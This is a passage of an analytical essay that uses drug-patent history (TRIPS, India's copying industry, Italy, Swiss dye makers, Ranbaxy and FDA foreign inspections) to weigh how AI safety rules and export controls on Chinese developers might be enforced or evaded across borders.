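Anthropic makes the strongest claims about Chinese dependence but wants to use it to lengthen the American lead. According to its *2028* (2026), Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones by smuggling American chips, renting them in foreign data centres and distilling American models. The company wants the US government to close these routes, which it estimates could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Like its chief executive, Amodei, the company expects a longer lead to make room for caution. It also thinks the lead would help the United States persuade China to cooperate on safety. Anthropic competes with the developers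 it describes, so it stands to gain from the restrictions.

Critics of export controls reply that developers who lose access to American technology will learn to work without it. Anthropic accepts that Chinese developers are innovating but thinks they cannot make up for their lack of chips, because finding better algorithms takes experiments that need computing power. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

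It also points out that China launched its major chip-industry programmes before the export controls began. This is evidence that the controls did not start China's drive for self-sufficiency, though they could still have strengthened it. An executive at a Chinese cloud company dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow that drive, but the executive needs those chips and so has a reason to say this.

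Even if Anthropic is right about chips, Chinese developers may find American models easier to replace than chips. They could collect more of their own training data or learn from one another's open-weight models. In the example above, a follower that learned to do without copying would move down the table's first column and up its last, and the leader would achieve less by stopping.

Cutting followers off could therefore make it harder to slow them by slowing the leader. If the United States blocks distillation and Chinese developers learn to manage without it, a later American pause will have less effect on them. In exchange, the United States would gain a longer lead, which it could use for safety work, as Amodei proposed.

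## The case that patents are the wrong comparison

Some researchers on AI governance treat TRIPS as a precedent. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists it with agreements on trade in goods, aviation and shipping, but warns that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models". A critic could go further and say that drug patents are the wrong place to look for evidence about AI safety rules. The following version of that argument is original. It has three premises:

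- A patent has an owner who looks for breaches and sues, while a safety rule may have nobody in that role.
- A drug patent costs patients in a haven money, so the haven gains by refusing it. A lax AI rule may harm people everywhere, including in the haven.
- Patents bind imitators, while safety rules bind the leaders.

The critic concludes that drug safety regulation would be a better comparison. One of the three differences between patents and AI rules makes an AI rule easier to break than a patent if nobody looks for breaches. But the other two make havens less likely, because a haven's own people would be at risk and its developers would have less to copy.

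### Who looks for breaches

Patents worked inside the countries that granted them partly because owners watched for infringement. But an owner could not sue where it held no patent, so this does not explain why havens such as India later closed. Drug companies contributed more to that change by lobbying, and AI developers bound by a costly rule could lobby in a similar way.

Private citizens can help enforce safety rules too. The US False Claims Act lets them sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, as Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* explains. Dinesh Thakur, a former executive of the Indian generic drug maker Ranbaxy, received about $49 million after accusing the company of sending false information to American regulators. A government could offer similar rewards to employees of AI developers.

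The American law would not be enough by itself, though. It covers false claims for public money, and the Ranbaxy suit succeeded because government health programmes had paid for the drugs. Most people put at risk by a dangerous AI model would not have bought anything from its developer, and neither would their governments. So the premise is partly right, but a government can do something about it.

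### Who bears the harm in a haven

An AI haven would expose its own people to whatever its developers built. Abiri cites a game-theory study of AI regulation in the United States, the EU, Britain, Russia and China, in which minimal regulation was never best for consumers and strict regulation was best when foreign competition was strong. This suggests that a government that cared only about its consumers would not want to be a haven. But governments also care about jobs, taxes and armies, which a measure of consumer welfare mostly leaves out.

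A government deciding whether to be a haven weighs what it gains against its own share of the harm and any pressure from abroad. As an original simplification, it will host the restricted work if

*G* > *s* × *H* + *P*

Here *G* is the country's gain from hosting, *H* is the worldwide harm its government expects, *s* is the country's share of that harm and *P* is the country's loss from outside pressure, such as reduced trade.

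Suppose that *G* = 10, *H* = 100 and nobody applies pressure. A country that would suffer 20% of the harm loses 20 by hosting the work, so it refuses. A country that would suffer 2% loses only 2, so it agrees, and other countries would have to impose a penalty of more than 8 to change its mind. If the first country's government believed the worldwide harm would be only 40, it would expect to lose 8 and would host the work too.

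The premise therefore holds for large countries that take the danger seriously, but it is weak for small countries and for governments that doubt the danger. The same reasoning applies to drug patents. A poor country that refused them bore little of the resulting loss in invention, so outside pressure could decide whether it adopted them. The patent record is still useful evidence of how much pressure it takes to persuade a government to join when it gains by staying out.

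### Whether leaders or followers must obey

Developers in a haven cannot copy an advance that the leaders have not made. But the best Chinese developers are only months behind, so this protection would weaken the longer the leaders waited.

Safety rules can also apply to imitators. A generic maker must show regulators that its copy is equivalent to the original drug. In the EU and Britain, a company can make minor changes to an approved medicine by notifying the regulator, but needs prior approval for changes that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) applies this approach to companies that modify someone else's AI model. They might have to show that the modified model meets the original's safety benchmarks, and a major change might need a new approval. A country could demand this of any company selling there, including a foreign one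 that built its product on an open-weight model.

### How American drug rules reach foreign factories

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) already uses the critic's preferred comparison, taking the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a model for controlling AI development in stages. A drug company must complete laboratory research and trials in people before the agency reviews its drug, and monitoring continues after the drug goes on sale. An AI regulator could similarly require approval before a developer trained a model, published its parameters or let customers use it over the internet.

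The FDA applies the same requirements to drugs for the American market wherever companies make them, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), a report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The system works as follows:

1. A factory registers with the FDA and lists the drugs it makes for American customers.
2. Before approving a new drug, whether a brand-name product or a generic, the FDA checks the record of each factory named in the application. It may send inspectors to see whether the company's data are genuine and whether the factory can make the drug properly.
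3. Once the drug is on sale, the FDA chooses factories for routine inspections according to risk. It also investigates complaints and other signs of trouble.
4. If a foreign factory fails badly, the FDA can issue an import alert, which stops its drugs at the border.

American law calls a drug "adulterated" if the factory's methods break the rules on good manufacturing practice, as domain-b's *Ranbaxy fined $500 mn by US regulator over drug safety lapses* (2013) explains. The FDA can therefore refuse a foreign drug because of how it was made, without finding a defect in the drug itself or claiming any power to close the factory.

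Companies can't easily escape this kind of rule by moving. GAO reported that by March 2021, 73% of the factories making active ingredients for American drugs were overseas, as were 52% of those making finished drugs. Many belong to the generics industry that grew after a 1984 law opened the American market to it. We can't tell from these figures whether American safety rules drove any factories abroad, since lower costs could also explain the pattern. But a company that moved its factory abroad still had to follow the rules if it kept selling to Americans.

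### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy's factories had to follow those rules, but the company falsified its records. Thakur, its former head of research information, said he went to the authorities after managers failed to act on his warnings about the problems. He sued in 2007. In 2008 the FDA banned about 30 Ranbaxy drugs after finding deficiencies at two Indian factories, Paonta Sahib and Dewas. In 2009 the FDA accused the company of falsifying test results and stopped reviewing applications for drugs made at one of the two factories, according to Business Standard.

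In May 2013 Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven federal criminal counts (Eban, 2013, *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’*). They included selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud and making false statements to the government. Among other things, Ranbaxy had given false dates for stability tests, which check whether a drug keeps its quality over time. It paid $500 million, of which $150 million was for criminal penalties and $350 million was to settle civil claims. This was the largest drug safety settlement with a generic maker up to that time, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013).

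The civil claims went back to April 2003, five years before the import ban. One of Thakur's lawyers called him the "original source" of the information behind the government's earlier actions, according to the Associated Press's *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013). The lawyer had an interest in crediting a client, but the account fits the fraud, because an inspector who reads a company's records will have trouble noticing that they are made up.

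American rules did little for Ranbaxy's customers in India. In September 2013 the FDA banned drugs from another Ranbaxy factory, at Mohali. After investigating, India's drug controller, G. N. Singh, announced that the company had broken no Indian law and that its operations would "continue in India as usual" (GaBI Online's *India’s drug regulator finds no problem at Ranbaxy sites* (2013)). The following year, Singh told an Indian newspaper that if he applied American standards to factories supplying India, "we will have to shut almost all of those", according to the biotechnology magazine GEN (2014). India's health ministry accused the newspaper of sensationalising the interview (Koul's *Health ministry junks media reports on DCGI, says country being maligned* (2014)).

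Singh's remark, if accurate, suggests that Indian companies could have some factories meet American standards and others only Indian ones. A rule on factory cleanliness may therefore spread less than one would expect from the cost of running two standards on a single production line.

When harms cross borders, the critic's point about worldwide harm counts against their preferred comparison, drug safety regulation, as well as against patents. A bad pill harms the person who swallows it, so an import ban protected Americans even while Indian patients went on taking drugs from the same factory. But attackers in a country where an AI model was legally sold could use it to find software flaws and harm Americans. Drug safety is a good comparison for AI products that harm their own users, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice.

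### What inspectors can find out

The FDA paused most inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. By 2023 it had resumed them, but it carried out 36% fewer than in 2019. GAO's figures show how far each country had recovered:

| | Inspections, 2019 | Inspections, 2021 | Inspections, 2023 | Factories subject to inspection, January 2024 | Factories per inspection in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
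| India | 305 | 9 | 212 | 592 | 2.8 |
| China | 167 | 25 | 90 | 487 | 5.4 |
| All foreign countries | 977 | 59 | 621 | 2,763 | 4.4 |
| United States | 694 | 306 | 444 | 1,980 | 4.5 |

The years are US fiscal years, which end in September, and the last column is calculated from the others. At the 2023 pace, the FDA would need about four and a half years to visit every factory once, both at home and abroad. Since it visits some factories more than once, others wait longer.

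On average, foreign factories were thus visited at least as often as American ones, but the visits were different. The FDA usually told foreign factories about inspections in advance, and its inspectors usually relied on interpreters the factory provided. In a trial that began in 2022, the FDA compared visits made with at most 72 hours' notice to visits announced at least eight weeks ahead, which is long enough for a factory to clean up and tidy its records.

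The share of FDA inspections that were unannounced has since risen from 47% in fiscal year 2025 to 87% in the first part of fiscal year 2026 at the agency's India office, and from 19% to 61% at its China office, according to Miller and Zeta in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*. Both are FDA officials describing their own agency's progress.

Staffing has been harder to fix. Between October 2021 and June 2024, the FDA hired 105 drug investigators into its main pool and lost 105. In June 2024, four of its seven investigator posts in India and seven of its nine in China were vacant. GAO advised the FDA to address the travel and workload that made investigators leave, but the agency had not done so by December 2025, according to GAO's *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities*.

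Host countries and factories can also obstruct the FDA. Chinese laws on espionage and national security helped slow the trial of surprise visits, and the FDA has warned two Chinese makers of drug ingredients for refusing its requests for records (RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight*). The FDA can save effort by relying on inspections by foreign regulators it trusts. It accepted 392 such routine inspections in fiscal year 2025, but all were of factories in the EU and Britain, not India or China, according to the FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*.

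The FDA does not always block a factory's drugs, even when inspectors find serious problems there. *Threat in Your Medicine Cabinet* (Cenziper, Rose and colleagues, 2025), a ProPublica investigation, found that over a dozen years the FDA let more than 20 banned foreign factories keep sending some of their drugs to the United States. The agency did not routinely test these drugs or make a point of telling the public about them. One of the factories belonged to Sun Pharma, which had bought Ranbaxy. A former FDA inspector said the agency had let in suppliers who should never have been there, and "now we can't go back".

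A market-access condition is only as strong as the country's willingness to do without the product. If American hospitals and companies came to depend on a foreign AI model, the US government might likewise hesitate to ban it after it failed a safety test. One advantage with AI is that regulators could run their own tests on a model they could reach over the internet. But they would still need the developer's cooperation to learn how it had trained the model or what it kept private, and for that they could depend on the company's records as much as the FDA did on Ranbaxy's.

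### How regulators agreed on drug tests

Regulators spread common standards for testing drugs with less pressure than governments used to spread patent rules through TRIPS. In 1990 the regulators and research-based drug companies of the United States, Europe and Japan set up what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Testing requirements differed between countries, so companies sometimes had to repeat trials on patients to sell the same drug in another country. The founders wanted to reduce this repetition, according to EUPATI's *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*.

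Experts from regulators and companies draft each ICH guideline together. Regulators then consult people in their own countries, and only regulators vote on adopting the final text, which they put into effect at home. To become a member, a regulator must show that it has already implemented some of the guidelines. By 2021 ICH had produced 67 guidelines, including a common format for drug applications and a standard for clinical trials, according to its anniversary history (ICH (2021)).

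That history mentions no trade threats, though an organisation has little reason to dwell on old disputes in an anniversary history. It does describe strong incentives to take part. A company that follows the guidelines can use one set of data to seek approval in several large markets, and regulators can share work. Citeline's *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'* reported that the World Health Organization also used ICH membership to decide which regulators it called "stringent".

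ICH did not need threats because a country gained little by staying out. A country that refused drug patents got cheap copies of the drugs, whereas one that insisted on its own testing methods mostly made companies repeat their work. A shared method for testing whether an AI model can carry out cyberattacks could spread in the same way, since developers would rather run one set of tests than several. A limit on training probably could not spread this way, because a country that rejected the limit might gain a lead.

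Even with these incentives, ICH grew slowly. It had 8 members in 2015, a quarter of a century after it began, and 25 by June 2026 (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, 2026). China's regulator had joined by 2018, but India, which has more factories supplying the American market than any other foreign country, was still only an observer in 2021. Agreement on a test also does not guarantee that companies report the results honestly. Ranbaxy had invented dates for its stability tests, and ICH published a new guideline on that kind of testing in November 2026.

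## What drug patent laws did to where drugs are made and invented

Drug copying grew where it was allowed, in Italy until the late 1970s and then in India, as we would expect if restrictions push an activity abroad. Drug invention, which is closer to the work that AI safety rules restrict, spread much more slowly, and patent laws had less influence on where it went.

### Dye makers in Basel

An early case concerns dyes. In 1859 a French chemist discovered fuchsine, a bright red dye, and the Lyon firm Renard Frères patented it. French courts held that the patent covered the dye itself, so rivals could not get around the patent by finding a better way to make fuchsine. Switzerland had no patent law at the time, and some French dye makers moved there. Basel, just across the border, became a centre of the dye industry.

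Some of the growth in Basel's dye industry was displacement rather than relocation, because it came from people who already lived there. Alexander Clavel, who began making fuchsine there in 1859, was French but had settled in the city years before anyone discovered the dye. Basel also had silk weavers who needed dyes, so the lack of patents was not its only attraction.

Clavel's business grew into Ciba, one of the companies that later formed the drug maker Novartis. Basel's companies invented many drugs even though Switzerland granted no product patents on drugs until the late 1970s. According to Reason, the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine, who oppose patents, point to this record and to Italy's. They write that, on the conventional view, such countries should have been the industry's "poor sick laggards".

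But a Swiss company could patent its drugs in the United States and other large markets and earn its profits there, so the Swiss record is weak evidence of what would happen if no country had drug patents. It does suggest that inventors depend more on the patent laws where their customers live than where their laboratories are.

### Italy before and after 1978

For more than a century, Italian law denied patents on drugs. Before 1978 Italy had the world's leading export-oriented generic drug industry, according to Scherer (2013), in *Patents, Monopoly Power, and the Pricing of Pharmaceuticals in Low-Income Nations*. Because Italian firms could start copying a new drug for patients at home, they had a head start in selling it to other countries without product patents, such as Greece, Spain and Argentina. The US Department of Defense also bought a patented antibiotic, tetracycline, from Italian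 copiers in the early 1960s, because American law let the government infringe patents for its own use.

In March 1978 Italy's Constitutional Court struck down the ban on drug patents, according to the legal site Mondaq. Multinational companies and some Italian ones had brought the case. Parliament put the ruling into law in 1982, and after that new drugs generally received Italian patents.

In a 1995 study, Scherer and Sandy Weisburst examined what followed Italy's new drug patent law. Italy's trade balance in drugs turned sharply negative from 1982, which Scherer considers almost certainly a result of the law. Italian spending on drug research grew, but much more slowly than that of multinational companies. According to Qian, in *Do Additional National Patent Laws Stimulate Domestic Innovation*, another 1995 study, by Pablo Challu, found that companies introduced fewer new drugs in Italy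 after the change.

The Italian evidence comes from one country, with no comparison group, and other things were changing there. Qian notes that Scherer and Weisburst named Italy's price controls as a possible confounder. Most Italian drug companies were small, and few had well-equipped laboratories. After the thalidomide disaster of the early 1960s, Italy had tightened its rules on drug testing and factory quality, and companies that could not comply had gradually left the market. So some of the industry's weakness predated the patent law.

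A trade balance can also worsen for two reasons. Italian firms may have exported fewer copies, or Italians may have imported more patented drugs that local firms could no longer copy. Only the lost export production could have moved to factories in another country.

Scherer writes that India's industry "rose to fill the gap". If so, Italy's new law helped move the copying to India rather than end it. Italy's loss was not permanent, however. The country is now the world's sixth-largest exporter of medicines, and its drug industry invests about €4 billion a year, more than half of it in research, according to Allora News' *Italy’s Pharmaceutical Champions Power a New Made in Italy*.

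### How India built a copying industry

After independence in 1947, India kept a strong patent law from British rule. A firm could patent a drug, along with every process for making it, for 14 years. Foreign companies held 68% of the Indian drug market in 1970 (Arora, Branstetter and colleagues, *Strong Medicine?*, 2008). Many Indians thought the law was preventing an Indian drug industry from developing.

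The Patents Act of 1970, which took effect in 1972, removed most of this protection. Inventors could no longer patent a drug itself, only one process for making it. A process patent now lasted five to seven years. Other firms also had a right to a licence, which cut the inventor's exclusive period to about three years, according to *Gains from Patent Protection* (Gupta and Stiebale, 2024).

An Indian firm could then legally copy a Western drug if it used a different process. Its chemists could work from the molecule's structure, which the inventor had usually published in a foreign patent application. The firm could sell the copy in India and in other countries without product patents. Indian firms were often selling copies within a few years of a drug's launch in the major markets.

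Foreign companies' share of the Indian market fell to 50% by 1980 and kept falling for another two decades. Existing Indian firms grew and many new ones started. By 1988–89 India was a net exporter of drugs. It exported more than 75% of its bulk drugs (the raw materials for medicines) and about 25% of its finished medicines.

Some buyers of Indian copies would have gone without the drug at the originator's price, so part of India's output did not replace Western production. India's total output therefore overstates how much production moved there from countries that enforced patents.

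### What else helped India

Arora and colleagues describe several changes besides the Patents Act that helped Indian drug makers:

| Change | Date | Effect on Indian drug makers |
|---|---|---|
| Price controls in India | In force by the 1980s | Low profits at home made firms look for customers abroad |
| Limited devaluation of the rupee | 1980s | Exports became cheaper for poorer countries, though imported raw materials cost more |
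| American law on generics (the Hatch-Waxman Act) | 1984 | A generic maker no longer had to repeat full clinical trials and could instead show that its copy was equivalent |
| Economic crisis, followed by trade reform | 1991 to mid-1990s | The rupee lost about two-thirds of its value against the dollar, and firms could more easily buy factories and sales organisations abroad |

The absence of drug patents allowed India's firms to copy drugs, and they were able to do so because India also had many organic and medicinal chemists, who could find new routes to known molecules. Many other countries had no drug patents but lacked such skills. *Are National Patent Laws the Blossoming Rain?* (Qian, 2010) reports that at least 40 developing countries did not grant product patents on drugs in the late 1980s. Scherer points out that many countries without drug patents could not make new drugs themselves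 and partly depended on suppliers in countries that had patents.

Timing also mattered. Taiwan and South Korea had capable engineers, but they adopted stronger patents before the Western market for generics had fully developed. Rising currencies and wages then made them less competitive as low-cost manufacturers. Indian firms still had a long transition period ahead when the American market opened.

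### HIV drugs

In 2001 a year's treatment with three HIV drugs cost about $15,000 in the poorest countries, and by 2012 the average was $127. The number of people on treatment in low- and middle-income countries rose from a few hundred thousand in 2001 to about 6.6 million by 2010, according to Scherer.

Indian firms were a large part of the reason. Cipla and Ranbaxy led exports of HIV drugs to Africa and parts of South-East Asia, at as little as 2% of the patent holders' prices. Brazil had adopted drug patents soon after TRIPS, but older molecules remained unpatented there, so its health authorities could buy from India. The drugs' original makers had to cut their prices or lose most of their sales in such countries.

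Prices also fell because international funds, charities and the US government bought in bulk and bargained hard, and because campaigners embarrassed the companies in public. Larger orders probably made production cheaper. But some prices had already fallen before the largest purchases began. Stéphane Lucchini and colleagues found that prices for seven HIV drugs in 13 African countries and Brazil fell by an average of 82% between 1997 and 2001. Prices tended to be higher in countries with product patents and lower for drugs with significant generic competition.

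The benefit therefore reached well beyond India. In Prague in 1994, for example, a pharmacist charged Scherer about $5 for a month's supply of a drug that cost $70 in the United States. The label read "made in India".

### Whether patents attract research

Drug companies say they need patents more than other industries do. In a British survey that Scherer cites, researchers asked companies how much they would cut research if every country forced them to license their patents at reasonable royalties. The average answer was 8%, but drug companies expected to cut 65%. The companies stood to gain from strong patents, though. The question was also about patents worldwide, so the answers don't show whether one country's patents bring research to that country.

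Qian (2007), in *Do National Patent Laws Stimulate Domestic Innovation in a Global Patenting Environment?*, tested this with 26 countries that adopted drug patents between 1978 and 2002. A simple comparison of countries with and without patents would mislead, because richer countries are more likely to have both patents and research. Qian therefore worked in two steps:

1. She paired each country that adopted drug patents with a similar country whose law did not change, drawing on a sample of 92 countries. She made one set of pairs with countries that had no drug patents and another with countries that had long had them.
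2. She compared how drug research changed within each pair. Her measures were American patents won by the country's inventors (weighted by how often later patents cited them), the industry's research spending and its drug exports.

Adopting patents did not by itself increase any of these measures, but research sped up in adopting countries with higher levels of economic development, education and economic freedom. Strengthening patent protection beyond a certain point appeared to reduce research, perhaps because inventors build on one another's work. The matching accounts only for differences between countries that Qian could measure, so unmeasured ones could still affect the result.

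In the 2010 companion study, Qian examined whether foreign companies moved into countries that began protecting their inventions. American and Japanese drug companies did not set up significantly more subsidiaries in these countries, but drug imports grew. A country that adopted drug patents in this period was thus more likely to import drugs from the companies that invented them than to attract those companies' operations.

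Canada in effect traded stronger drug patents for more research when it changed its law in 1987. To help the law through parliament, drug companies had promised to raise research spending to 10% of sales by 1996. Canada looks like a counterexample because three studies found that drug research rose significantly after the change, but the companies met their target in 1993 and growth then slowed substantially.

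*The effect of Intellectual Property Rights on domestic innovation* reports a more favourable result. It covers 74 countries and measures invention by the number of patents their inventors sought in Europe, again weighted by citations. Drug patents increased invention, but the effect did not last, and developing countries gained significantly less than rich ones. Both studies therefore suggest that patents encourage invention most in countries that already have the ability to invent.

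### Whose diseases companies study

Kyle and McGahan studied which diseases companies worked on. If drug patents in poor countries rewarded invention, companies should have begun more work on diseases common there as those countries adopted TRIPS. For each of 84 groups of diseases, they counted the drugs that entered the first stage of human trials each year from 1990 to 2006. They measured the market for a drug by the number of people who died of the disease, and separated deaths in countries with drug patents from deaths in countries without them.

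In high-income countries with patents, a 1% larger market was associated with about 0.35% more new trials. This was nearly the same for diseases found everywhere, such as cancer, and for "neglected" diseases, such as tuberculosis, that mostly kill people in poorer countries. In lower-income countries, with or without patents, a larger market was not associated with significantly more trials.

The result for neglected diseases in rich countries depends heavily on HIV, which the paper counted as neglected even though it had attracted a great deal of research in rich countries. When HIV was moved to the other group or left out, the similarity between the two groups disappeared, but the finding for poorer countries held up. When companies were allowed three years to respond, a larger market in middle-income countries with patents was associated with more trials for diseases found everywhere,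 but the results for neglected diseases there were still not significant.

In a 2008 draft, Kyle and McGahan also examined location, which can't be inferred from the number of trials per disease. They found that less wealthy countries that complied with TRIPS had more partnerships with foreign firms, more new local firms, and more drug projects involving their researchers. But these differences were not consistently significant, so Kyle and McGahan described the evidence as weak.

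### Indian research after TRIPS

India is a harder case for the view that patents do little, because research there surged at about the time the government agreed to adopt them. Arora and colleagues followed 315 Indian drug companies from 1990 to 2005. They asked how much investors valued a company's research, using the equation

log(*V* / *A*) = *q* + *β* × (*R* / *A*)

Here *V* is the company's market value, *A* is the cost of replacing its physical assets, *R* is its stock of research spending, and *q* stands for other influences. The number *β* measures how much more investors will pay for a company that does more research.

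The estimate of *β* rose sharply from 1990–94, when nobody knew whether India would have to adopt drug patents, to 1995–99, and again to 2000–05, as the law approached. The rise was concentrated in companies that already had strong technical skills, such as those with an FDA-approved factory. Research spending and patents also grew.

But most of the research did not concern new drugs. By mid-2008 Indian inventors held about 620 American patents, most of them owned by the drug companies in the study. Arora and colleagues read a sample of the patents, and the vast majority were for new ways of making drugs. Investors placed no extra value on companies' patents for products. The rise in the value of research was not statistically significant among companies without American approval to sell a generic.

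Many of the inventions helped companies enter the American generics market. Brand-name companies also patent a drug's ingredients and the processes for making it, and some of these patents outlast the main one, so a generic maker needs a way to make the drug without infringing them. Ranbaxy developed a way to make the antibiotic cefaclor that avoided more than 70 process patents, which led to a joint venture with the drug's originator, Eli Lilly. By 2005 the companies in the study had permission to sell 143 generics in the United States, and by mid-2008 Indian companies had permission to sell more than 400. Among the 12 companies with both approved generics and American patents, over half of the patents concerned the ingredients of those generics.

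Arora and colleagues conclude that TRIPS mattered "not as a carrot but as a stick". The Indian market was too small for its new patents to reward much research, as Grossman and Lai's theory predicts. But TRIPS threatened the old business of copying drugs for countries without patents, while the cheap rupee and the American market gave companies an alternative. Because these changes came at about the same time, the study cannot separate their effects exactly.

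Gupta and Stiebale tried to isolate the effect of the patent law by comparing companies within India. Companies whose products came from patent-heavy industries had more to gain from the reform. The study compared these more exposed companies with less exposed ones in the same broad sector, before and after the law changed. The more exposed companies filed more patents and spent more on research, and the increase lasted for several years. They also renewed more patents and filed more abroad, which suggests the patents had some value.

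Process patents grew disproportionately. Companies' production costs fell while average prices did not change significantly, so profit margins rose. This is better evidence than Qian's that a national law can increase local research, because it compares companies under the same government and in the same economy. But it covers all manufacturing, so it provides little evidence about whether Indian companies began to discover drugs. The reform also lengthened process patents to 20 years, which made it more worthwhile to patent the kinds of improvements Indian companies already knew how to make.

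### Why the copying factories stayed

India began granting product patents on drugs in 2005 to meet its TRIPS deadline. Many people expected prices to rise sharply as foreign companies drove makers of copied drugs out of the market. One study predicted price rises of 100% to 400% for a group of antibiotics if that happened.

Duggan, Garthwaite and Goyal (2014), in *The Market Impacts of Pharmaceutical Product Patents in Developing Countries*, studied about 1,000 molecules sold in more than 6,000 products. About a third of the molecules had an Indian patent by the end of 2011. The patent office decided on applications at different times, and companies could not easily predict its decisions. Duggan and colleagues could therefore compare a molecule's price before and after its patent with the prices of molecules that had not received one.

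A patent raised the average price by about 3%. The rise was about 6% for drugs that the United States had approved between 1996 and 2004, and about 20% for molecules with only one seller. The quantity sold hardly changed. Molecules that received patents had an average of 14.6 sellers in early 2006 and 14.7 in early 2011.

Duggan and colleagues think the effects were small partly because companies already making a newly patented drug could continue if they paid a reasonable royalty. The government seldom controlled prices or issued compulsory licences, but the threat that it would may have kept prices down. The 20% price rise for drugs with a single seller may better predict the effect on later drugs, which nobody in India would have copied before the patent.

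India's new law thus did not close the factories that the old law had helped to build, because firms kept the equipment, skills and customers they had already gained. For the same reason, a country that tightens a rule may not undo past displacement. The new law also did not bring new drugs to India noticeably faster, which Duggan and colleagues attribute to the small gain in profits.

### Why copiers were slow to invent

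By 2008, 36 years after India's Patents Act took effect, no Indian company had produced a new drug with major commercial success. Eight companies had new compounds in clinical trials. Only one compound was close to sale, and its developer, Dr. Reddy's, had licensed it to a Danish company. In 2013, the diabetes medicine saroglitazar became the first drug discovered and developed in India to reach Indian patients.

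Arora and colleagues give several reasons. India had plenty of chemists for the middle stages of research, but too few molecular biologists for the early stages and too few organisations that could run the large trials at the end. Inventing a drug is also expensive and likely to fail, and shareholders did not want to put a profitable generics business at risk. Some companies put their discovery work in a separate organisation to protect the main business.

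Experience in copying drugs was not always useful for inventing them either. An executive at the Indian company Glenmark said the company preferred not to hire reverse-engineering scientists for drug discovery. The executive explained that one person could do the copying, but discovery needed chemists, biologists and other specialists to work as a team.

Companies found work between copying and full invention. Ranbaxy developed a once-a-day form of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin and in 1999 licensed it to Bayer, the drug's original inventor, for $65 million. Dr. Reddy's started from a Japanese molecule that makes the body more sensitive to insulin, developed two better ones of the same type, and licensed them to Novo Nordisk. Such work uses the skills that companies build by copying, and it is less risky than full invention because others have already shown that the approach works.

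Legal copying can itself hold invention back. Arora and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which an Indian company can copy a foreign drug, invent a related one, do both or do neither. The following values come from putting sample numbers into their formulas and ignoring the cost of copying:

- Selling the copy alone is worth 100.
- Selling the new drug alone, in competition with the foreign original, is worth 59.
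- Selling both is worth 133, because some patients who buy the new drug would otherwise have bought the company's own copy.

A company that already sells the copy therefore gains only 33 by inventing, while a company that cannot copy gains 59. If the research costs 45, the company copies while copying is legal and starts inventing when the government bans it. If the research costs 70, the ban stops the copying and no research replaces it. Critics of TRIPS expected India to lose copying without gaining research. Arora and colleagues think some of the strongest companies came closer to replacing copying with research, while many others moved into generics for Western markets.

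### China

China's patent law excluded drugs until 1992, according to Qian, and Chinese companies long concentrated on generics and drug ingredients. They have since begun to invent drugs that Western companies want to buy. In 2022 the American company Summit Therapeutics agreed to pay the Chinese company Akeso $500 million up front for rights to ivonescimab, a cancer drug. In a trial that Akeso ran in China, lung cancer patients on ivonescimab went a median of 11.1 months before their disease got worse, compared with 5.8 months for patients on Merck's best-selling Keytruda. In 2025 Pfizer paid another Chinese company, 3SBio, $1.25 billion up front for rights to a similar drug.

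By 2024, some counts also showed more new trials of drugs in China than in the United States. Trial counts are weaker evidence of invention than large payments from foreign companies, because many trials test drugs that are not new.

There are several explanations for this change, and they are hard to separate:

- **Patents:** Chinese companies can now protect their drugs at home. But the patents came in the early 1990s and the large foreign deals about 30 years later, so patents cannot be the whole explanation.
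- **Learning by copying:** Scherer lists China with Japan and South Korea as countries where companies built up skills through imitation and then moved on to more inventive work. India's record suggests that this step is not automatic.
- **Faster regulation:** From 2015 the Chinese regulator cleared a backlog of applications and made it quicker to start trials. It also adopted international testing standards, which made Chinese data more useful to foreign buyers.
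- **People and money:** Scientists returned from American universities and companies, and investors and the Chinese state paid for new laboratories. From 2018 the Hong Kong stock exchange let biotechnology companies list before they had any revenue.
- **Foreign customers:** Chinese inventors can license their drugs to companies that sell in the United States, where prices are higher and patents are strong.

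Patents probably helped once the other conditions were in place. That would fit Qian's finding that patents encourage research in countries with more education and economic development. The American market matters much as it did for the Swiss companies, because inventors in China can earn their largest rewards under another country's patents.

China's successes also resemble the intermediate work that Indian companies did, but on a much larger scale. Ivonescimab attacks two targets that separate Western drugs had already shown to be useful in treating cancer. A company can invent a valuable drug this way without being the first to discover how to treat the disease.

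The drug cases therefore suggest that moving the capacity to copy drugs is different from moving the capacity to invent them. India became a net exporter of copied drugs about 16 years after its Patents Act took effect, but it took 41 years to bring a home-grown drug to its own patients. China needed about three decades after it began granting drug patents to develop the capacity to invent. Firms in both countries had to find scientists, money and customers, which a lenient law could not provide.

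Those decades are a poor guide to AI because Indian drug companies began with little research of their own, while Chinese AI developers already train models that are months behind the best American ones. The drug record also can't show how followers would do if the leaders stopped inventing, since Western drug companies kept inventing throughout.

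## How the TRIPS negotiations spread drug patents

India agreed to give up the freedom to copy drugs, even though its drug makers had built an industry on it. So did Brazil, Argentina and dozens of other countries that invented few drugs. Their governments had little reason to do this on their own, because they could let others pay for invention. The United States and its allies gave them a reason through trade linkage, which means making trade benefits depend on adopting a rule about something else. The TRIPS negotiations took about eight years, and India took another eleven to grant product patents on drugs.

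### Deadlock at WIPO

Before TRIPS, the main patent treaty was the Paris Convention of 1883, which WIPO administers. The convention let each country decide what to patent and for how long. When the TRIPS talks began, more than 50 countries granted no patents on drugs, according to South Centre's *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement* (2025). Its author, Carlos Correa, led the commission that instructed Argentina's negotiators.

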